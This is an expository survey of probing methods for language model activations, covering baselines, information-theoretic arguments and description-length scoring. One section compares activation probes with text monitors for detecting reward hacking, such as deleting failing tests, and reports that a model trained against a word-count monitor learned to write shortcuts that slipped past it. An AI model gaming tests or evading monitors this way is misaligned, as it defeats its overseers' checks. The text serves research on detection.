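*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) predicts which mathematics problems a model will solve, so that a company can send only the hard ones to an expensive model. It compares linear probes with two text baselines, TF-IDF and the length of the question in characters. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, when the model gives its single most likely answer, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length, so the activations clearly add information beyond these baselines. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the linear probe reaches only 0.68, while length alone reaches 0.73. Comparing that probe only with chance would not have shown that length is the better predictor.

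### What an activation retains of the neighbouring words

Input embeddings contain no context, so a probe on a later layer may beat a probe on them merely because the later activations carry traces of the surrounding words. Many researchers assumed this couldn't matter much. They argued that a probe given one word's activation at a time can't combine information from several words, so the network must have combined it.

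Zhang and Bowman (2018) suggested testing this assumption by training a probe to name a word from the activation of the word next to it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, did this for ELMo and BERT, with 8,282 possible words to choose from. In BERT, the probe named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. It named even words three positions away correctly 14.7% of the time. On the input embeddings, its best accuracy was about 12%. ELMo's best scores for adjacent words were lower than BERT's, at about 44%, and Kunz and Kuhlmann ask whether BERT does better on syntax probes simply because it keeps a more exact record of the context.

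The rival explanation, called the context-only hypothesis, is that the probe itself learns the grammar, using only the identities of neighbouring words. The obvious baseline is a classifier that gets the words in a small window around the target. If the probe does no better than this classifier, nearby words are enough to explain its score.

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that no existing baseline can reject the hypothesis, because nobody knows what else the network encodes and how a baseline differs from it. This is a serious problem for the claim that activations contain a grammatical tree, but less serious for the more modest claim that a layer makes parts of speech easier to read. A network that works out a word's part of speech has to use the word and its context, so we should expect to find traces of both either way.

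### Why untrained networks do well

Zhang and Bowman also used recurrent networks with random weights as a baseline. Trained and random networks often got similar scores. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) recount in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that this became a strong criticism of probing.

Random layers preserve much of the information in their input. A random layer multiplies its input by random weights, and two different words almost never end up with the same vector, so a classifier can still tell them apart. Random attention or recurrent connections also mix in some of the surrounding words. With enough labeled examples, a probe can learn which of these scrambled vectors go with which answer. This is how Li and colleagues' MLP probe tagged almost 48% of words correctly on an untrained GPT-2.

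A probe that learns this way can score well on the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and meaning, and found that many test items also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test by looking it up. In a dataset for dividing sentences into short phrases, such lookups give the correct label for 90% of the test items.

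When items that a lookup could solve were removed from the test sets, an MLP probe on the phrase dataset lost 32% of its accuracy with a randomly initialised BERT and only 10% with the trained one. Random networks lost more than trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. In four of the other six, few test items were solvable by lookup, so removing them changed little. The near-ties between trained and random networks were therefore partly due to test items that a lookup could solve.

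Researchers build an untrained-model baseline either by resetting every weight, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-2, or by keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo. The second version is harder to outperform because it retains what the model learned about individual words. Even when a probe does much better on the trained model than on this second version, the reason may be that training improved the encoding of context in general, without producing a representation of the property in question.

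### Controls during a model's training

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the copy from step 0 as its untrained baseline. One task is to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a linear probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance.

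Two further controls replace the activations with the prompt's tokens and with random numbers. Accuracy stayed near chance in both. The random-number result shows that the classifier can't succeed on unrelated inputs. The token result is less informative, because prompts that share a noun always fall in the same fold. When "keys" is in the test fold, the classifier has had no training examples from which to learn that the word is plural. A probe on the trained input embeddings might still classify it correctly, since plural nouns may have similar vectors, so it would be a stricter test of what the layers add.

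He and colleagues also probe the weight matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary and turns the model's last activation into a score for each token. They examine when these vectors begin to separate 35 categories of words, such as names of animals. A probe could seem to recognise animals when it only detects that animal words are rarer or longer than average. To check for this, they probe a table of each token's frequency, length and similar traits, draw random sets of tokens with matching traits, and shuffle labels among tokens with the same traits.

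In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) rises from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. By step 1000, all 35 categories score above the 95th percentile of both the matched sets and the restricted shuffles. A last control puts variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the train–test split. This lowers the final median to 0.841, so these near-duplicates account for some, but not most, of the original score.

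If a probe does nearly as well on a random projection of the activations as on the full activations, the two groups differ along many directions at once, as they would if they came from different datasets. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent components, projecting onto 64 random directions typically shrinks the distance between the two averages by a factor of √(64/4,096), or one-eighth, from 2.56 to 0.32, and the best accuracy falls from 90% to about 56%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a 64-dimensional random projection as a baseline for probes that read features of stories about blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally. The probes generally did better than the projection, but this comparison doesn't show whether they detect intention or the words that suggest it.

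### Reward-hacking probes against readers of the text

A coding model is reward hacking when it gets a good score without doing the task, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing its program. Several groups published probes for detecting reward hacking in 2026, and some compared them with monitors that read only the text.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough comparison. The researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to take shortcuts on programming problems and tested their detectors on 40,552 attempts at problems outside the training data. Each detector had to rank attempts with shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem, so recognising the problem didn't help. The table gives the average AUROC separately for problems where the model could edit the tests and those where it couldn't.

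| Detector | All | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 features of the final code | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| CodeBERT, a small trained text model | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| TF-IDF | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Activation probes plus code features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The probe appears to have a large advantage over a prompted language model but practically none over 22 simple features of the code. The features do better than the probe where the tests are editable, probably because 98% of the shortcuts in that setting change the test file. The labels also favor the features somewhat, because they come from a GPT-5.4 judge that read the finished files and had access to some of the same features. Combining the probe with the features gives the best result, so the two kinds of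 evidence are still partly independent.

The probe has practical advantages that these scores don't measure. It works before the model has finished writing, and it was harder to evade than word counts. When Jiang and colleagues used the TF-IDF detector as a penalty during further training, its AUROC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, as the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of these shortcuts. A penalty based on the 22 code features also remained effective throughout the 240-step experiment, so the weakness was specific to word counts.

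The blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a starker version of the same result in a smaller experiment. It trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic and planted in the prompt a wrong answer that the grader would accept. The model learned to copy that answer. A probe on the activations detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the output matched the planted number detected it perfectly. The probe scored 0.565 before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful.

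Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the chain of thought. This is a good reason to run both, but it doesn't show that the probes are better overall, since the language models may also catch cases that the probes miss. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) can't show whether probes are better either, because it scores its monitor against GPT-4o's judgments of the written answers, so every disagreement with GPT-4o counts as the monitor's mistake.

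A prompted language model can also miss information that is in the text. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with probes and TF-IDF on nine tasks about chains of thought. On six of them, the best probe or TF-IDF classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor. On the task of predicting whether a model would soon stop reasoning, the GPT-5.2 monitors predicted that it would in at least 93% of cases on unfamiliar data, when the true rate was 50%. A probe that beats only a prompted monitor may therefore still be using cues that are plain in the text.

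### When the text gives the label away

If a text baseline such as a word-count classifier performs as well as a probe for fear, this shows only that the dataset can't distinguish a representation of fear from a record of the words. The model may well represent fear when it processes "I was scared", even though the word "scared" is enough to choose the label.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive problems from one benchmark, inductive problems from a second and abductive problems (choosing the best explanation) from a third. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But because each type came from a single benchmark, the probe could have been identifying the benchmark instead.

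They then used linear regression to predict each activation from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. The test can't support that conclusion, because benchmark and reasoning type coincide, so the subtraction gives all three types nearly the same average activation. When the averages are equal, the best weights for a logistic regression are zero, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of such a representation.

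Fixing this requires better data, such as the minimal pairs described earlier. The two examples in each pair differ only in what decides the label, so most of their words can't help predict it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two design to partly separate a prompt's format from its purpose. Its probes for whether a model is being tested respond mostly to the structured format of benchmarks. The same problem could also affect experiments like Heidari and colleagues', which compare test prompts with ordinary conversations.

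If a dataset combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, the questions the model answers correctly are almost the same as the questions about the past. Kazei weakened this link by adding 153 obscure questions about the past, two-thirds of which Qwen3-1.7B got wrong. Within that group, the correctness probe scored 2.5 points below the best text baseline.

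Another approach is to remove the words that best predict the label. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this lowers the AUROC of probes for malicious prompts from 1.0 to below 0.10. The drop shows that the probes depend strongly on those words, but a score below 0.10 is far worse than guessing. The probes ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones nearly every time, so removing the words must have introduced a new cue that misled them.

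*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) drops every test example that contains any of the 50 most predictive words. For sentiment, this lowers TF-IDF's AUROC by 14 points but a transferred activation probe's by only about 2, from 0.966 to 0.944, which is good evidence that the probe detects more than keywords. The filter is useless for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) because it removes all of them from the test set.

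Testing probes on a type of scenario left out of training helps prevent them from scoring well just by learning the wording of particular scenarios. Yu and colleagues wrote their controlled stories from 11 templates in eight types of scenario, then trained probes on seven types and tested them on the eighth. The stories also vary in names and phrasing, and never state outright whether an act was intentional. The published accuracies combine these stories with a second set, adapted from Reddit posts and split at random, so they don't isolate performance on unseen scenarios. In the combined results, probes for intention and obligation approached 90% balanced accuracy in the three Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes also beat TF-IDF at most layers in these models.

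## Whether a probe should be simple: the mutual information argument

Hewitt and Liang's results favour small probes, because a small probe is less able to memorise the labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication.

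### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a label T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half of all sentences are true and half are false, the entropy of the label is 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If 99% are true, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because guessing "true" is almost always right.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and a representation R,

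I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

where H(T|R) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once R is known. Suppose R is a single digit, 0 or 1, that matches a balanced true-or-false label in 90% of cases. After we see the digit, the two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A feature that gives the right answer nine times in ten therefore removes only about half of the uncertainty.

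### Why a better probe gives a tighter estimate

To compute H(T|R), we would need the true probability p(t|r) of each label given each activation, which nobody knows. A probe provides an estimate, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) for the correct labels, and probes usually train by minimising it. Pimentel and colleagues split it into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = E[−log₂ p(t|r)] + E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]

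E stands for the average over examples. The first part is H(T|R), the quantity we want. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative and is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. So the cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T|R), and

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Suppose three probes read the digit in the example above. All of them choose the label that the digit indicates, so each is 90% accurate and accuracy alone can't distinguish them, but they assign that label probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Their cross-entropies are 0.64, 0.47 and 0.68 bits respectively, which gives lower bounds on the mutual information of 0.36, 0.53 and 0.32 bits. The true value is 0.53 bits, so the highest bound is the closest.

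On this account, there is no reason to penalise a probe's extra capacity, because it can't push the bound on mutual information above the true value, apart from sampling error. This holds only when the bound is estimated on held-out examples. The best probe isn't always the largest, because a large probe can overfit.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore say that Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task. A probe that has memorised which words are usually nouns still has to recognise each word from the activation, so it has extracted information that was there. They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, when learning a language involves so much of it. Hewitt and Liang had noted that the MLP probe tends to tag names like "Systems" as plural, and cited this as a drawback of low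 selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so simple probes are more likely to misread the representation.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they change the representation instead of the labels. A control function c removes something from R, and the gain is the information lost with it:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

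Their control functions remove context by mapping a word's activation back to the word and then replacing the word with a fixed vector. One function uses vectors from fastText, a method that learns them from large amounts of text. The other uses a one-hot encoding, which identifies only the word. In practice, this means training one probe on the activations and another on the fixed vectors, much like the input-embedding baseline.

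They tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. The two tasks were to predict a word's part of speech and its dependency label, which names the grammatical relation between the word and its parent. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both words. For every estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The table gives some of the results, in bits.

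| Task and language | Label entropy | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
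| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, each time by less than 9% of the label's entropy. On dependency labels, it beat fastText in all eleven, by 1.2% in Turkish and up to 12.2% in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor probing task because most words are hardly ambiguous.

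The 12% gain looks small because it is a share of the label's total entropy. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the dependency label, and BERT removes more than half of that.

The negative gains shouldn't exist in theory, because c(R) is computed from R and can't contain more information about the label than R does. They arise because each probe has its own error, so the estimated gain equals the true gain plus the control probe's KL divergence minus the BERT probe's. Each information estimate is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the true gain. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no remedy for this.

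The one-hot results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that these experiments measure mutual information. A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, so it has at least as much information about the label as any other fixed vector for that word. Yet fastText vectors left less uncertainty about the label in every language and on both tasks, probably because the probes had limited training data. If a word was missing from that data, a probe could learn nothing about its one-hot vector, but the word's fastText vector would still resemble those of similar words. The experiments measured how much the probes could learn from the labels they had.

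### Control tasks compared with control functions

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways to choose a probe, if the controls are properly random. They rearrange the earlier formula to

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

A probe can thus have a low loss because the mutual information is high or because its KL divergence is low. Zhu and Rudzicz match these two causes to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations and conclude that the dichotomy is valid after all. But the match is loose. Even a KL divergence of zero can't bring the loss below H(T) − I(T;R), so a probe that has "learned the task" in this sense has only read the representation well.

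Next, they subtract the loss on the real task from the loss on the control. Write T′ for the random label of a control task, and KL′ for the probe's divergence on either control. The differences are

control task: I(T;R) − I(T′;R) + KL′ − KL + constant

control function: I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) + KL′ − KL

If T′ is independent of R and c(R) is independent of T, the middle terms are zero. Both criteria then equal the mutual information plus errors of the same form.

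Neither of the original proposals meets these conditions. Hewitt and Liang's MLP could predict most of their random tags, so T′ is far from independent of R. A fastText vector contains most of the information about a word's part of speech, so c(R) is far from independent of T. When all the probes use the same representation, the middle terms are the same for all of them and don't affect the ranking, but KL′ still does. With Hewitt and Liang's labels, KL′ reflects how badly a probe memorises. If the labels are pure noise, memorising them doesn't help on new examples, and the proof assumes that the probe ignores its input. The equivalence therefore covers controls closer to shuffled labels than to Hewitt and Liang's task. It also requires measuring selectivity in cross-entropy, whereas Hewitt and Liang used accuracy.

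Zhu and Rudzicz tested the two criteria on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 probe settings. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, so a setting's rank on one criterion barely predicts its rank on the other. They describe this as high agreement because it is on par with what they call strong baselines, the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but those are also low, at 0.06 to 0.18.

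Belinkov cites this work as showing that the criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice. The theoretical claim holds under the conditions above, but the correlations don't support the practical one. The qualitative results are better evidence that the criteria agree, because under both, smaller probes generally did better and a small weight decay helped.

### If every sentence has its own representation

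The mutual information view has a consequence that threatens probing itself. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can increase its information about T:

I(T;f(X)) ≤ I(T;X)

Let S be a sentence and R the activations that a network computes from it. Then I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). Assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then some function, however complicated, turns R back into S. Applying the same inequality to that function gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), so the two quantities are equal.

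BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. With perfect probes, the gain over a word-type control would be the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the label once we know the word. This gain would be the same for every network that gives different sentences different activations. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

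They call the uniqueness assumption mild, since there are only countably many sentences and a network has uncountably many points to map them to. This doesn't prove the assumption, because a network could map every sentence to the same point. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove it for decoder-only transformers, the type that most chatbots use. A transformer with smooth components depends smoothly on its weights (technically, it is real-analytic). So for any two different prompts, either all possible weights give both the same final activation, or only a set of measure zero does, which random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. Weights that give the two prompts different activations are easy to construct, which rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent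 steps keeps this probability at zero.

They also searched for collisions in six language models and found none in about 5 billion comparisons between the final-token activations of 100,000 prompts. Given the activations at every position of one layer in GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation.

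The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which isn't a decoder-only model, and it doesn't account for the rounding that real computers do. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. The assumption therefore looks safe at ordinary precision.

Nikolaou and colleagues regard their result as a sound foundation for probing, because a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. But the theorem also applies before training, so a randomly initialised transformer's final activation has the same mutual information with any property of the prompt as a trained one's. Li and colleagues' MLP probe was about twice as accurate on GPT-2 as on an untrained copy, a difference that mutual information doesn't explain.

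### Information that a limited predictor can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead conclude from the same inequality that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. They point out that giving every sentence a unique integer would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, but nobody would find the integers as useful.

They build on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could break the code. For any realistic reader, decryption makes the topic far easier to predict. Xu and colleagues capture this by restricting the predictor to a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the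 family can approach:

H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

Here f[r](t) is the probability that predictor f gives to label t after seeing r. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor in V can reach without seeing R. V must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, for example by setting its weights to zero, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the coefficient of determination (R²) times the variance of the target. An ordinary probing experiment scored by cross-entropy already estimates usable information for the chosen kind of probe.

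Computation can create usable information, as shown by the earlier rule that a sentence is true exactly when two components have the same sign (a form of XOR). Suppose the components, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The next layer computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | True | 0 | 2 |
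| 1 | −1 | False | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | False | 0 | 0 |

The two components determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. Their linear usable information is zero. The two true points are exact opposites, so any weights that raise the score of one lower the score of the other by the same amount. The same goes for the two false points. Cross-entropy penalises the drop more than it rewards the rise, so the best linear probe sets its weights to zero and gives every point a probability of 0.5. (A straight line can still put three of the four points on the correct side, so the accuracy of a linear classifier could reach 75% even here.)

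In the next layer, a + b is 2 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. A linear probe with the score 10(a + b − 1) has a cross-entropy below 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like. Linear usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information is still 1 bit. The false points can no longer be told apart in this layer, but the label doesn't depend on which one was the input.

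Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve layers above its input embeddings. When they trained linear probes to predict parts of speech, the uncertainty left after probing fell from 0.336 bits at the input embeddings to 0.117 at layer 4, then rose to 0.161 at layer 12. Yet if every layer keeps sentences distinct, the mutual information between the label and a layer's activations for the whole sentence is the same at every layer.

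*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this idea from labels to datasets. It proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The measure excludes content that looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

### Choosing the family

Usable information depends on V, the chosen family of probes, so it leaves open whether a probe should be simple. Hewitt and colleagues regard the family as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. A linear probe is right for testing whether a property is linearly readable, while a stronger probe would test a different hypothesis.

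Without a limit on its complexity, a probe can succeed almost automatically. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a similar problem in causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sufficiently complex mappings achieved a near-perfect match even for models that couldn't do the task.

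In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues propose choosing V by copying a component of the model. To probe for grammar, they copied an attention head, because attention heads are the only components of a transformer that can access several words at once. A linear probe copies the final layer of a language model, which scores tokens by weighted sums. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models handle features of speech such as intonation, uses linear probes for this reason.

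They trained this probe to predict each sentence's whole dependency tree. For English, they used a deep network to estimate the total information about the tree, which came to 31.2 bits per sentence. The attention-head probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained BERT. A more restricted version, similar to earlier syntax probes, recovered only 23 bits at best, so probes that are too simple can underestimate what the model's own components could read. These figures describe what an attention head could extract if trained to do so, but BERT's actual attention weights did not closely resemble syntax trees.

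Usable information doesn't account for the amount of labelled data, which also limits a predictor. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the 2020 argument to include it, by defining the information available to an agent that has seen N labelled examples and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this quantity, so a network's computation can increase it. The quantity can also be negative. With very few labels, the many components of BERT's representations led the agent to overfit, and it did worse than if it had ignored the representations. As N grows, the quantity approaches usable information for the agent's family of predictors, or mutual information if the family includes the true probabilities.

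### What a representation adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide information in the representation. For example, a representation might record a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, which is exactly the information missing from a baseline given only the word. Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on this representation would still do worse than the baseline, and the difference would be negative.

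Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One receives B joined to the activation, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. Scored by cross-entropy, the difference estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

They applied this to a question Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's first or second layer better represents parts of speech. When they simply subtracted the input embeddings' score, the first layer added 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's lead. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that easier access to word identity explained part of that lead, but it doesn't support the reversed ranking that selectivity had given. On dependency labels, the first layer kept a clearer lead, at 1.00 bits against 0.87.

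Conditioning on the input embeddings made a larger difference in RoBERTa. Between layers 4 and 12, the uncertainty about the part of speech rose by 0.044 bits for a probe on the activation alone, but by only 0.007 bits (from 0.109 to 0.116) for a probe that also received the input embedding. The later layers evidently make word identity harder to read while keeping nearly all of the information that context contributes. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the trends across layers.

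Conditional gains can still mislead when the data change. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies well, a network has to infer how much their true effects differ. Garg probed for the studies' total precision, using their reported sampling variances as the baseline. On a new distribution of studies, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that the full input could add to the baseline also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation got worse.

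Garg therefore places each score between a floor, which is what a simple description of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. By the data-processing inequality, no probe can beat the true ceiling. The distance between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

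Garg applied this normalisation to the conditional probe and got a score of 0.95 on both distributions. The new data contained less information about the target, but the networks recovered about the same share of it. Garg could check this because the true ceiling can be computed for simulated studies. For most real tasks, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low inflates the share.

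Garg also computed text-only floors for well-known probes of language models, setting the ceiling to 1. Counts of short letter sequences in place names predicted locations around the world with an R² of 0.61, and published probes on Llama-2 recovered 63–77% of the headroom between that floor and the ceiling. But for places in New York City, the floor was 0.33, and the published scores were 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

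In Othello, a baseline that used the identity of the player who placed each disc, but ignored the flips that change a disc's colour, was 80% accurate, compared with 74% for the linear probe for black, white and empty squares. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored well above its baseline of 81%, so that result shows that the network tracks flips.

Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents the attributes.

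## Measuring how easily a property can be extracted

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs a few dozen weights and a hundred labelled examples, while the other needs a million weights and a hundred thousand examples. Early researchers limited their probes by hand. Zhang and Bowman gave theirs less training data, and Hewitt and Liang made theirs smaller. Later methods include the effort of extraction in the score itself, measured by how complex the probe is, how many labels it needs, or how far its weights have to move from what we assumed before training.

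There is some evidence that ease of extraction affects a model's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues (2021) that a feature's extractability after pretraining, together with the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data, helps predict how much it influences the fine-tuned model's decisions.

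### Sending the labels to someone who has the activations

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a communication problem. Alice has a list of activations and their labels. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

Without a probe, Alice can use a uniform code, which needs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. With a probe, she can encode each label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A label with probability 0.5 needs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 needs about 0.01 bits. The sum of these code lengths is the probe's total cross-entropy.

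But Bob can't decode the message without the same probe, so Alice has to send that too. If the probe has memorised every label, the labels take almost no bits to send, but the probe takes more because its weights now store them. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and the probe. Voita and Titov estimate it in two ways.

The variational code pays for the weights explicitly:

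L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree in advance on α, a prior probability distribution over the weights. The distribution β describes the trained weights, including how precisely each one has to be known, and E averages over weights θ drawn from β. The KL divergence between β and α is the number of bits needed to send the weights.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the task requires that weight to be 1, give or take 0.1, encoding it takes 3.3 bits. If the tolerance is only 0.01, encoding it takes 6.6 bits. If the task doesn't require the weight at all, β can stay equal to the prior, and encoding the weight takes no bits. Training minimises the whole formula, so a probe keeps a weight only if the weight saves more bits on the labels than are needed to encode it. Voita and Titov use a different prior,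 which encourages the probe to drop whole neurons.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block's labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on that block and end up with identical weights. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, both train again on the first two blocks, and so on. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and θᵢ are the weights learned from the first tᵢ examples, the total is

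L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ (i = 1 to S−1) log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i+1 | their activations)

For example, the 1,600 training sentences from the invented truth experiment could have two representations, A and B. Half the sentences are true, so the uniform code needs 1,600 bits.

| Block | Labels | Labels already sent | Bits per label, A | Cost, A | Bits per label, B | Cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
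| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 0.60 | 240 | 0.95 | 380 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 500 | 0.40 | 440 | 0.70 | 770 |
| Total | 1,600 | | | 780 | | 1,250 |

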